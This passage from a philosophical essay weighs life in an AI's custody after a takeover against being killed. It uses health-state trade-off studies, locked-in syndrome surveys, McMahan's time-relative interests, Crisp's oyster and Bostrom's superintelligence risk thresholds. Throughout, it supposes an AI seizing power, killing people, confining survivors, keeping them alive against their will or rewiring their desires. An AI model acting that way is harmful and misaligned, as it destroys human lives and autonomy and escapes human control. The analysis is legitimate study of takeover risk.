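| *Health values of the seriously ill* | 1,438 seriously ill hospital patients | 0.73 |
| Ayalon and King-Kallimanis | National sample of older Americans | 0.69 |

The averages hide large differences between people. The standard deviation was 0.28 in Tsevat's study and 0.32 among the seriously ill. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis found that women, and people who rated their health as worse, were more willing to give up years. A single weight for everyone in custody would hide similar differences.

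*Individual differences in the use of the response scale* points out that these time trade-off answers depend partly on how people feel about the time they are giving up, as well as on quality of life. Some people refuse to give up any life for a small improvement in health, which pushes the weight towards 1. Others care less about distant years than near ones, which pushes the weight down because the years they would give up come last.

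The second effect could distort the calculation for custody. Suppose a man considers each year in custody 0.6 as good as an ordinary year, but cares about later years 3% less with each year that passes. He would swap fifty years in custody for about 21 ordinary years, so a researcher would record a weight of 0.42. If we then applied connection weights that also fall by 3% a year, we would discount his later years twice and value his custody at 10.8 weighted years instead of 15.5. If the researcher asked about ten years, as is usual, the recorded weight would be 0.56 and the error would be small. Questions about short periods are a safer source of weights for this method, even though custody might last for decades.

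Illness is also an imperfect model for custody. It restricts what people can do with their bodies but leaves their country, laws and family largely as they were. Comfortable custody would do almost the reverse. The trade-off studies are more relevant to confinement, where people would lose many of their usual activities, though they might be healthy. The assumed weight of 0.6, a little below the averages in the table, seems low for comfortable custody but reasonable for confinement.

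### Imposed change and extreme dependence

Research on work suggests how much it matters whether people choose a change in their lives. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) concludes that people who leave the workforce voluntarily may have much better well-being than those who leave involuntarily, even when their material circumstances are the same. It adds that financial dependence can itself erode people's sense of agency, and that policies that meet only material needs probably won't ensure well-being.

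A takeover would impose a much larger change on everyone and make everyone dependent. The finding is therefore a reason to give comfortable custody less weight than its material comforts would suggest. It is weaker evidence about living without power permanently, because people who lose their jobs keep their other freedoms and can look for new work. People who leave work against their will may also differ in health or temperament from those who leave by choice.

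Long imprisonment would be a misleading model for confinement by an AI, which could be worse than prison in some ways and better in others. People confined by an AI might have no expectation of release and nobody outside to visit them or appeal on their behalf, as most prisoners do. But they wouldn't have the stigma of a conviction, and they might live with their families instead of strangers. If they could run their own daily lives, their custody would have almost nothing in common with prison.

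People with locked-in syndrome depend on others even more than prisoners do, because they need help to eat, move and often breathe. The condition usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves people conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs. Most can still move their eyes, and they communicate by blinking or through a computer.

The neurologist Steven Laureys and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*. Participants rated their well-being from −5 (the worst period of their life) to +5 (the best period before the syndrome). *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that, of the 65 people whose responses the researchers analysed, 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they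 considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with how much they took part in social life.

Practical Ethics objects to headlines saying that most locked-in patients are happy. Fewer than 40% of the people invited gave usable answers, and the survey could not include anyone who was unable to communicate. In a more detailed breakdown quoted in the post, 17 people felt as well or almost as well as in their happiest times, 21 gave lower but still positive marks, and 18 rated their lives as somewhat bad or worse. The other nine fell in between, and the 72% seems to include them. Without them, 58% gave positive marks, which is still far more than most people would expect.

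Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, followed members of the same association. In 2007 they sent questionnaires to 197 people, and 67 replied. Six years later, 39 of the 67 replied again. The median well-being score was 1.5 in 2007 and 3 in 2013. Of the 30 people who gave a score in both years, 21 reported the same or better quality of life. Eleven of the 39 had developed chronic pain or come to need a new medical device, such as a feeding tube, but their scores were not clearly lower than the others'.

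People who communicated with a yes-no code reported lower well-being than those who did not (a median of 2 versus 3). People who could move around in an electric wheelchair tended to score higher. Both patterns suggest that small amounts of control over their lives may matter a great deal to people who have lost almost everything else. The sample was too small to establish this, and neither difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

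The scale compares a person's present life with their own best and worst periods and has no point for being dead, so a positive score does not show that someone would rather live than die. In Laureys's survey, 58% said they would not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia. Rousseau and colleagues found more support for resuscitation, with 67% in favour in 2007. These scores therefore can't be turned into quality weights, although they make it hard to believe that nearly total dependence always brings the weight close to 0.

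Like people in custody, locked-in people depend completely on others' goodwill. But their carers usually want them to do well, doctors and courts can intervene if a carer mistreats them, and the rest of the world goes on as before. People in custody would have working bodies but no such protection. Many would also be grieving for people the AI had killed.

### Good lives or lowered expectations

Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times that adaptation might explain why elderly patients were so unwilling to give up time. People often get used to an illness or disability they once thought unbearable. If people in custody also adapted, their contentment could mean that life without power was good, or that they had learned to expect very little.

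Rousseau and colleagues discuss response shift, a set of three changes that can affect how people report their quality of life as they adapt. In recalibration, people change their internal standard, so a day they once called bad now counts as average. In reprioritisation, they change how much they care about different parts of life. In reconceptualisation, they change what they mean by quality of life.

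A woman who loved mountaineering might rate her life as highly ten years after an AI confined her to a shelter as she did before. If she has only recalibrated, meaning that she feels worse than she used to but has forgotten how good her life was, her rating is too high on any theory. If she now cares more about music and conversation, and enjoys them as much as she once enjoyed climbing, a hedonist should accept her rating. A desire theorist would have to decide whether her old wish to climb still counts. A list theorist could say that she has found new goods, but would still count the loss of her freedom.

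Asking people to trade years partly avoids recalibration, because a month is the same length for everyone. In Tsevat's study, patients' ratings of their quality of life correlated only modestly with their trades (0.28). Even so, the woman might refuse to give up any time because she no longer remembers what the mountains were like.

One commenter on the Practical Ethics post argues that people's own assessments can't settle how good their lives are, because people adapt to terrible circumstances and can end up leading very bad lives. Another replies that this is circular, since it assumes that a life can be very bad without feeling bad. The reply is correct, but there are independent reasons to doubt that contentment is enough for a good life. Nagel's adult with the mind of a contented infant seems to have suffered a disaster, even to people who have no theory of well-being to defend.

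Unlike the person in Nagel's example, the locked-in patients remember their former lives and understand what they have lost. Many still value the lives they have, and their testimony deserves more trust than that of people who don't know the alternative. Likewise, an adult who remembered life before the takeover and still considered custody good would be a fairly reliable witness, provided the AI had not altered their mind. Someone who had grown up in custody, or who could learn about the past only from the AI, would be much less reliable.

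People who imagine custody today may make the opposite mistake. Tsevat and colleagues also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients, usually spouses or adult children, to predict the patients' answers. On average, their predictions were too low by 0.05, and a fifth were too low by at least 0.25. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a review of research, notes that locked-in patients' quality of life is more positive than carers and relatives tend to assume. In *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, which covered 19 locked-in patients with motor neurone disease, caregivers overestimated how depressed the patients were, though 26% of the patients did have clinically significant depression.

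Correcting for the average error in Tsevat's study would raise a weight of 0.6 only to 0.65. But the study's predictions came from close relatives who could see the patient, and people imagining life under an AI could be much less accurate. They might also be too optimistic, for example if they pictured comfortable custody and the AI provided worse conditions.

If people do adapt, the weight should change over time. Suppose the first two years of custody have a weight of 0.3 and the rest 0.7. Over fifty years this comes to 34.2 quality-adjusted years, an average of 0.68 per year. The 80-year-old would get 6.2 from ten years, an average of 0.62. A painful adjustment would therefore take up a larger share of an old person's remaining life.

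### When custody would be worse than death

Custody is worse for someone than being killed if the total value of its years is below zero. The lowest weight the ten-year trade-off question can produce is 0, when a person gives up all ten years. Other versions allow negative weights for years that are worse than being dead. In *Social preferences for health states associated with acute myeloid leukemia*, 120 people valued stages of the disease. Remission averaged about 0.6, and leukaemia that no longer responded to treatment averaged about −0.12. The standard deviation for that stage was above 0.5, so many people gave it a positive value.

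None of the evidence suggests that losing a vote, or even most of one's daily freedom, would usually make life worse than being dead, though severe and lasting suffering could. The hardest cases mix many tolerable years with some terrible ones. To assess them, we need to decide whether weak psychological ties to one's future self reduce the importance of future suffering as much as that of future benefits.

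McMahan suggests that they don't. He compares two choices. In the first, we can either save a 60-year-old stranger, who will then live to 80, or arrange for someone who lives to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would die at 60. Both options add twenty good years, but most people would think there is more reason to save the stranger, who already exists and has a strong interest in living longer. In the second, we can either prevent an existing person's terrible suffering, or arrange for someone who will never suffer like that to exist instead of someone who would. Here McMahan thinks the existing person's claim is not much stronger, if it is stronger at all.

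The asymmetry is that an existing interest adds a lot to the reasons for giving someone a benefit, but much less to the reasons for preventing suffering. McMahan thinks that someone's distant future, if they have only weak ties to it, is like a different person's future in the relevant respects. If suffering matters almost as much whoever suffers it, weak ties to a future are a poor reason to discount the suffering in it.

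Suppose the 30-year-old would live for forty years in custody at quality 0.3, followed by ten years of severe suffering at quality −1. Counting every year equally, the total is

40 × 0.3 − 10 × 1 = +2,

so custody is slightly better than being killed. The illustrative connection weights fall by 3% a year. If they apply to every year, the good years are worth

0.3 × (1 − e^(−1.2)) / 0.03 ≈ 7.0,

and the bad years count for

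(e^(−1.2) − e^(−1.5)) / 0.03 ≈ 2.6.

If the weights apply only to the good years, the suffering counts in full:

| How the years count | Good years | Bad years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 12.0 | −10.0 | +2.0 |
| Every year discounted | 7.0 | −2.6 | +4.4 |
| Only good years discounted | 7.0 | −10.0 | −3.0 |

Discounting every year makes custody look better than being killed for the 30-year-old, because the suffering comes last and so loses most of its weight. If only the good years are discounted, being killed is better. The bad years can also be partly discounted, and custody is then worse than death if the ten bad years have an average weight above about 0.70. Their average weight under the full discount is 0.26.

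The total also depends on when the terrible years come. If all ten came first, it would be −3.5 with every year discounted and −4.8 with only the good years discounted. An adult could therefore have reason to prefer death at the takeover if the AI was cruel at first and milder later, even though the undiscounted total would still be +2.

This is only one way to put the asymmetry into numbers, and McMahan does not give a formula. He claims that an interest in avoiding suffering matters more morally than an interest in an equally large benefit, but he denies that it is a stronger interest. So the −3.0 may be a better guide to whether someone else has reason to keep the 30-year-old alive than to the strength of the 30-year-old's own interest in living.

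The calculation can imply that a newborn would be better off dying at birth than living an ordinary life without a takeover, which is very hard to accept. Suppose the child would have 76 good years followed by four years of severe illness at quality −1. A newborn's weak ties reduce the value of the good years to about 3.0, while the illness counts for −4. The total is about −1, although almost everyone would consider this a life well worth having.

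McMahan can avoid this conclusion because he allows even distant happiness to compensate for suffering in the same life, but that also weakens the case for −3.0. If the forty good years compensate at their full value of 12, they outweigh the ten bad ones, and custody is no longer worse than death. Whether to accept −3.0 therefore depends on whether good years that matter little to a person now can still make up for suffering later.

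The answer would matter less if people in custody could choose to die. Someone who could choose an assisted death before the ten terrible years would still have the forty tolerable ones, worth 7.0 weighted years to them at thirty. An AI that kept people alive against their will would take that choice away. Losing that choice would be more likely than any other loss of power to make custody worse than being killed.

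## Very long lives and choices under risk

In the standard example, people live as long in custody as they would have without a takeover. If the AI instead kept them alive for centuries, the number of years could matter far more than their quality. On the life-comparative account, 1,000 years in custody at quality 0.05 are worth 50 quality-adjusted years, as much as the ordinary life the 30-year-old would have had. If custody lasted 1,001 years, the takeover would count as a small benefit to them, even though each year would be barely better than being dead.

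### Haydn and the oyster

A thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp (1997) makes this hard to accept. An angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be successful and popular, and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks to be Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

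If each year of Haydn's life has quality 1 and each year of the oyster's has quality 0.01, the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than 7,700 years. The oyster enjoys its ten millionth bask in the water as much as its first. Crisp expects many people to deny that any length would be enough to make the oyster's life better. He aims the example at Jeremy Bentham's hedonism, which values a pleasure by how long and how intense it is. He notes that it is also a problem for many other theories of well-being, if they allow enough of one good to make up for the loss of another.

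A hedonist could answer that some pleasures can't be traded in this way. In Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a woman compares drinking ice-cold lemonade with reading *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She may judge that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel's wit and characters. If she is right, no number of years with only mild comforts could match an ordinary life. But we could get from Haydn's life to the oyster's in many small steps, each lowering the quality slightly and making the life ten times as long. On the hedonist's answer, a tiny drop in quality would have to outweigh any number of extra years at some step.

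Crisp also considers a version in which the angel changes the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's pleasures very strongly throughout its life. He thinks a hedonist must accept that the oyster's life could then be better. So if hedonism is true, an AI that rewired people to love a nearly empty existence could give them excellent lives. People who find that unacceptable have a reason to reject hedonism, whatever they think about the length of a life.

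### What an endless life is worth to someone now

The time-relative interest account limits the value of extra years in a different way. With the illustrative connection weights, which fall by 3% a year, an endless life at quality 1 is worth

1 / 0.03 ≈ 33.3

weighted years to an adult now. The first century accounts for 31.7 of them, and the rest of eternity adds only 1.7.

The 30-year-old's fifty ordinary years are worth 25.9, so even endless custody would match them only at a quality of

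25.9 / 33.3 ≈ 0.78.

At quality 0.6, endless custody is worth 20.0 and the 30-year-old still loses by the takeover. At 0.05 it is worth 1.7.

The break-even quality is lower for people with less time left. It is about 0.91 for the newborn and about 0.26 for the 80-year-old. The newborn's low multiplier cancels out because it applies to both futures. At quality 0.6, endless custody would be worth more than twice as much to the 80-year-old as the ten years they would otherwise have had.

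The weights also narrow the gap between the baselines. Bostrom's 1,400 years is a life expectancy that assumes the same small chance of dying each year, so it is worth 32.6 weighted years. Fifty years in custody at quality 0.6 are worth 15.5. Compared with the very long life, the 30-year-old therefore loses 17.0 weighted years in custody, or about 52% of the loss from death. Without the weights, this figure was 98%. Compared with an ordinary life, it is 40% with or without the weights.

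This makes the low-quality millennium much less attractive, but it doesn't solve Crisp's problem. The soul in heaven has no memories or plans that connect it more closely to the early years of either life than to the later ones. It is asking which life is better as a whole, and on the life-comparative account the oyster's life is still better if it is long enough. The time-relative interest account explains only why someone already alive would have little reason to want such a life.

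The limit also applies to excellent lives. If the 30-year-old could have 1,400 wonderful years instead of fifty, their interest in living would increase by only about a quarter, from 25.9 to 32.6. Many people would find that increase too small. Slower weakening would raise the limit. At 1% a year, an endless life would be worth 100, and custody at a quality of only 0.39 would match fifty ordinary years.

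### Whether a very long life would stay good

Using the same quality weight for every century assumes that people don't tire of living. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that they would. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) sets out his argument, which he based on Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who is 342 years old and bored with life. Williams thought she had run out of categorical desires, the desires that give someone a reason to go on living. A wish to finish a novel may be a categorical desire, but a wish to have a tooth fixed usually isn't, because people want that only if they are going to live anyway.

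According to Williams, having a character means being disposed to seek some experiences and not others, and only a finite range of experiences suits any one character. Someone who lives long enough will have had them all. They could avoid boredom by becoming a very different person, perhaps through a series of separate lives with no memory of the earlier ones. But Williams also thought that a future is worth wanting only if it is suitably related to a person's current aims, and these later lives would not meet that condition.

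Greene replies that boredom depends on how repetitive experiences seem, which depends on memory. A man who has forgotten his last visit to a restaurant can enjoy the same meal as if it were new. If his memories fade gradually and his life is varied enough, he may never notice that he is repeating anything. Greene suggests spacing very similar experiences a few hundred years apart. This could work in comfortable custody, where people could travel and change careers. It would be much harder in a shelter, where one week might be exactly like the next.

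Technology might also prevent boredom directly. Greene points out that nobody thinks drugs for depression turn the patient into someone else, even though they act on the brain, so a future treatment for boredom need not do so either. But if an AI held people in custody, it would probably control the treatment, and it might be hard to tell a cure for boredom from rewiring people to approve of their confinement.

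On the time-relative interest account, fading memory is a loss, because memory is one of the ties that give people a reason to care about their future. Parfit (1973) points out that a person can have continuity of memory with a day they no longer remember. Someone whose memories fade gradually could therefore remain continuous with their earlier self for thousands of years while the direct links disappeared.

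Greene considers whether such a person would survive. They would not survive on a theory that requires direct memories. David Lewis accepted a similar result for Methuselah, the biblical figure who lived for centuries, and thought his life might contain many overlapping people. Greene replies that most psychological theories of identity count ties other than memory, and that many require only continuity. Survival is easier still on McMahan's view, because it depends on the brain. But Greene's reply concerns identity, and McMahan's connection weights could still fall as memories faded.

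The forgetting that keeps life fresh for a man of 900 therefore gives him less reason, at thirty, to want to live that long. Suppose his ties to his future self weaken by 3% a year, and a perfect memory would slow this to 1% but leave him so bored after 200 years that every later year had quality 0. At thirty, his life with a perfect memory would be worth about 86 weighted years to him, compared with 33 for an endless life with fading memories and no boredom. These figures are invented, and character and long-term projects might hold a life together even as memories faded. But the example still shows that avoiding boredom is not all that matters when someone decides now whether to want a very long life.

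If the weight given to each year falls by 3% annually, boredom that sets in after 200 years hardly matters, because all the later years together are worth less than 0.1 of a good year now. If every year counts equally, boredom could remove 1,200 of the 1,400 good years. It could also matter a great deal when good years are discounted, if it became a kind of suffering and distant suffering kept its full weight. At quality −0.05, those 1,200 years would count for −60, more than outweighing the discounted good years before them.

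Some people think that a life is complete after about seventy years, long before boredom would be a problem. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, since pouring more into a full cup adds nothing. He suspects that it appeals to people because extra years now often bring illness, loneliness and dependence. If an AI kept people young and healthy alongside their friends and families, it is hard to see why further years should lose their value at seventy. This reply applies to people in an AI's custody only if their conditions are good.

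### Bostrom's model of superintelligence for existing people

The prospect of a very long life affects decisions most when getting it means risking the shorter life a person would otherwise have. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

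Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and half the world's population is younger than about 30. A successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when

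(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* must be below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on how long a life superintelligence could provide. If people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be only 33%. Bostrom also accounts for quality of life. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case, but only from 97% to about 99% in the 1,400-year case.

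Bostrom also discounts later years, usually by 3% a year, and assumes that in each case, with and without superintelligence, the death rate stays constant over time. A life expectancy of 40 years is then worth 18.2 discounted years, and one of 1,400 years is worth 32.6, so the highest risk of being killed by superintelligence at which launching it is still worthwhile drops to 44%.

Bostrom also allows each added year to be worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either slightly more than doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, though they should if every year were equally valuable. To represent this, Bostrom raises a person's total of discounted quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Doubling the total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a 50% chance of doubling it is not worth a 50% chance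 of dying. Combined with the 3% discount, this lowers the threshold to 35%.

Developers could wait while research makes superintelligence safer, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long they should wait. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% now and falls by 5% of its current level each year. With no discount and no change in quality of life, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is just under nine years, when the risk would be about 32%. With a 3% discount, the best wait is about 15 years, and the risk at launch is about 23%. In Bostrom's calculations, long delays are generally best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses neither very fast nor very slowly.

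### Two reasons to discount the future

Bostrom's 3% discount and the illustrative connection weights use the same formula for different reasons. Bostrom's discount is a pure time preference, which means caring less about a good simply because it comes later. Parfit (1984) calls this attitude the bias towards the near. A connection weight falls because the present person has weaker ties to the person who would enjoy the good. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, quotes Parfit's distinction between a discount for time itself and one for the weakening of these ties.

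A time preference and a connection discount can give very different answers for the same person. With a 3% time preference alone, a newborn's 80 ordinary years are worth 30.3, because a newborn's future is no further away than an adult's. The connection weights reduce that value to 3.0. If an AI rewired the 30-year-old on the day of the takeover and halved their connection weights, their future would be no more distant. If it preserved their memories and character for centuries, the case for a connection discount would weaken, but a time preference could stay at 3%.

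Someone could discount later years both out of time preference and because they feel weakly connected to their later self, but applying a discount for each risks counting the same thing twice. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* reports studies in which people discounted future money and good days at work less when they felt more connected to their later selves. These results suggest that part of what researchers measure as time preference reflects weak connection.

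Ahmed argues that the rate of a connection discount would fall over time, because some ties between a person's present and future selves disappear much faster than others. People forget most ordinary days quickly but may keep a character trait for decades. The ties that remain after ten years are mostly durable, so the connection weakens more slowly from then on.

Someone who discounts like this can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. In Ahmed's exaggerated example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units to gain 30 on Thursday. By Tuesday, Wednesday is so close that she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day. Ahmed takes this as a reason to think such discounting is irrational, although one could reply that such losses come with caring about the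 ties that really exist.

Uneven weakening also matters for very long lives. Suppose half of the 30-year-old's ties weaken by 10% a year and the other half by 1%. Fifty years of ordinary life are then worth 24.6, close to the earlier 25.9, but an endless life is worth 55 instead of 33.3. Endless custody would match an ordinary life at a quality of about 0.45 instead of 0.78, so custody at 0.6 would be a gain over an ordinary life. A constant 3% rate may therefore work reasonably well for an ordinary lifespan but be badly wrong over centuries.

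### Adding survivors in custody

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the highest tolerable chance of it could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. We can check this by adding custody to the model. Let *G* be the value of life after a successful launch, *N* the value of an ordinary life and *C* the value of custody, and let *s* be the share of people who survive a takeover. Launching is better for the average person when the chance of a takeover is below

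(*G* − *N*) / (*G* − *sC*).

Suppose that half of all people survive, in line with Greenblatt's estimate, and that they live in custody for another 40 years on average at quality 0.6. If every year counts equally, *C* is 24 and the threshold is

(1,400 − 40) / (1,400 − 12) ≈ 98%.

With a 3% discount and constant death rates, *C* is 10.9 and the threshold is

(32.6 − 18.2) / (32.6 − 5.5) ≈ 53%.

Custody makes little difference to the undiscounted threshold because an average of 12 extra quality-adjusted years is tiny beside 1,400. It is a much larger share of the discounted values. The same calculation with Bostrom's other adjustments gives these thresholds:

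| Assumptions | Takeover kills everyone | Half survive in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counted equally | 97% | 98% |
| 3% discount | 44% | 53% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after success | 72% | 79% |
| The same, with diminishing value of added years | 61% | 70% |

The constant death rate noticeably affects the results, because under it some people die soon and others live much longer than 40 years. If everyone lived exactly 40 more years without superintelligence or in custody, and success meant an endless life, the discounted thresholds in the second row would be about 30% and 38%.

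If a takeover would kill half of people instead of everyone, the highest tolerable chance of takeover rises from 44% to 53%, but the average person's chance of being killed at that threshold falls from 44% to about 27%. The acceptable chance of death is lower because the people who survive a takeover also lose something.

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the chance of doom could stand for the expected share of people who die. That works if all the survivors get the very long, good life. If we used it for a takeover that killed half of all people and left the other half in custody, a 44% limit on expected deaths would seem to permit an 88% chance of takeover, when the correct limit is 53%.

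The threshold could reach 100% if the AI greatly extended the survivors' lives. If every year counts equally, it reaches 100% when half of all people survive in custody for 1,400 years at quality 0.06, a life not much better than that of Crisp's oyster. With a 3% discount, their quality of life would have to be about 1.12, better than an ordinary life now. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore plausible only if later years count for nearly as much as early ones, or if far more than half of people survive in good conditions.

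Custody can also lower the threshold. One reader objected that Bostrom's paper leaves out futures much worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If the surviving half lived at quality −0.6 instead of 0.6, the discounted threshold would fall to about 38%, below the 44% for a takeover that kills everyone.

The average also hides large differences in age. With a 3% discount and half of people surviving in custody for as long as they would otherwise have lived, the threshold is about 10% for the newborn in the standard example, 27% for the 30-year-old and 80% for the 80-year-old. This fits Bostrom's observation that old and sick people have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon. (The newborn's connection multiplier makes no difference here, because it reduces every outcome equally.)

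The best wait before launch is also shorter if some people would survive a takeover in custody, because they would lose less from a failed launch than people who are killed. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait was about 15 years with a 3% discount. It drops to about 12 years if half of people would survive in custody.

### Objections to the model

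Another reader applied the 97% threshold to a case with a certain outcome, in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing everyone else. A person who doesn't know which group they would be in faces the same odds as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, so the simplest model rates the two equally. The reader thought almost everyone would find such a deal horrible, and that Bostrom's gamble was even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

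Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy if the risk were below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what it leaves out, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing a random group of people might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the outcomes were exactly the same. A lottery that kills 97% of people gives everyone equal chances but very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would count against it.

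These replies defend the calculation but also limit what it can justify. A measure of each person's expected loss leaves out whether someone wrongs them by imposing the risk. The reader also pointed out that launching can still be the best choice under the later models at a high risk, such as the 32% in the nine-year example, so rejecting the 97% figure alone does not remove the objection.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises the paper for considering only people alive today and for focusing on their well-being instead of what they want. He thinks that if we asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would not say even 1% and would think the question was mad.

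Diminishing value can't explain why someone would refuse even a 1% risk. With the 3% discount, the threshold falls to 1% only if the power is below 0.02. Bostrom uses 0.74, and the studies he cites usually find values between 0.65 and 0.85. People who refuse a 1% risk must therefore doubt that they would get the long life, not want it very much, or care about things the model omits, such as their children or the survival of humanity. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. That argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to survive.

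Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a way to avoid criticism. The paper seems to favour moving quickly, but if critics attack that advice, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one point of view. Bostrom does say in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Replying to similar complaints from readers, he said he would not endorse this point of view as the whole truth, and that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Still, he ends the paper by recommending, with qualifications, rapid progress towards superintelligence and perhaps a pause just before full deployment, so critics can reasonably treat it as more than a theoretical exercise.

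Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The differences between age groups make this demand harder to dismiss. At a 50% chance of takeover, with the 3% discount and half of people surviving in custody, launching would be a good bet for the 80-year-old but a terrible one for the 30-year-old. Averaging over the two would not give the 30-year-old a reason to accept it.

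## Testing the result against the Epicurean view

Every figure so far for what a person loses by being killed depends on the assumption that missing good years is bad for someone who no longer exists. Epicurus, a Greek philosopher who taught in Athens around 300 BC, denied this. He wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us, because good and bad depend on sensation and death ends all sensation. If he was right, the 30-year-old loses nothing by dying painlessly in a takeover, and living in custody may be worse.

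### The argument in the Letter to Menoeceus

Epicurus gives his reasoning in only a few lines, so modern defenders have had to fill it in. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, starts by separating three things that people call death. Dying is a process that happens to a living person and can be painful. Death is the moment when life ends, and being dead is what follows. Epicurus's claim is about being dead, and Rosenbaum reconstructs the argument for it like this:

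1. Nothing can be bad for a person unless they are able to experience it at some point.
2. A person can experience something only if it begins before they die.
3. Being dead does not begin before a person dies.
4. Therefore a person cannot experience being dead, and being dead is not bad for them.

The conclusion leaves room for a painful process of dying, and for a death that is bad for the person's family.

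Rosenbaum supports the first premise with the example of someone born deaf. A terrible performance of a Mozart symphony can't be bad for this person, because the sound has no effect on them. The dead can't hear, see or feel anything, so by the same principle nothing can be bad for them.

The premise requires only that a person *could* experience the bad thing, which protects it from Nagel's objection that a betrayal can be bad for a man who never learns of it. Rosenbaum replies that the man was at least able to feel its effects, whereas a dead man is not.

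The Mozart example supports Epicurus less if the performance is good. Someone who would have loved music may be worse off for never hearing any, even though no sound ever affects them. Rosenbaum could answer that this person exists while missing the music. But then his argument depends on whether the victim exists rather than on what they can experience.

### Whether a victim must exist

McMahan thinks Epicurus's argument ultimately depends on what he calls the Existence Requirement, that a person can be the subject of a misfortune only if they exist when it occurs. He distinguishes this from two requirements about experience. On the narrow one, an event is bad for someone only if they experience it as bad. On the wide one, it only has to affect their conscious experience. Being killed meets the wide requirement because it ends experience, so even someone who thinks that only experiences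 matter can consider death bad.

McMahan uses the case of a man on holiday on a remote island to distinguish being alive when something happens from experiencing it. On Friday the man's life's work collapses back home. A shark kills him on Sunday, before the news can reach him on Monday. Under the narrow requirement, the collapse was no misfortune for him, because he never knew about it. The Existence Requirement allows it to be a terrible one, because he was alive when it happened. Examples of harms that people never feel therefore don't refute Epicurus's argument. Nagel's adult with the mind of a contented infant doesn't refute it either, because he still exists.

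McMahan challenges the Existence Requirement itself by changing the timing, so that the man's work collapses just after the shark kills him instead of just before. It is hard to believe that this turns a terrible misfortune into none at all. McMahan also thinks the requirement is a mistaken generalisation. Most misfortunes, such as toothache, do need a living victim. But people object to death precisely because they won't exist when they could have been enjoying life, so death's difference from other misfortunes doesn't show that it can't be bad.

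A problem with giving up the Existence Requirement is that people could then suffer misfortunes that occur after they have ceased to exist. An AI that kills a doctor in the takeover might harm her again ten years later by demolishing the hospital she founded. McMahan thinks only a view such as hedonism, on which nothing matters to a person except their experiences, would let us say that death is bad for her and the demolition is not.

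Frugé shows in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason* that a defender of the deprivation account can accept a weaker version of the requirement, that nothing can be good or bad for a person *in itself* unless they exist at the time. The 30-year-old would have existed during the fifty years they lose, and on the deprivation account, being dead is bad only because it prevents those years. Epicurus's conclusion needs the further claim that nothing can be bad for a person even *indirectly* unless they exist at the time. Pointing out that the dead don't exist gives no obvious support for that claim.

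Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, similarly argues that if all good and bad lie in sensation, being dead is not bad in itself, but dying could still be worse than living on. If pleasure is good, a longer life with more pleasure in it would seem better.

Frugé also argues that the stronger requirement would ruin ordinary planning. To block the deprivation account, an Epicurean has to deny that years after a person's actual death could have had any value for that person. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to train as a doctor, and an AI will in fact kill her in two years. Relative to her actual life, the decades she might have spent treating patients would be worth nothing and give her no reason to prefer medicine. Everyday choices affect how long people live in ways they can't predict, so people comparing possible futures would nearly always misjudge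 how valuable those futures were. Frugé thinks it more likely that Epicurus was wrong, especially since we rely on the same kind of reasoning to assess the Epicurean argument.

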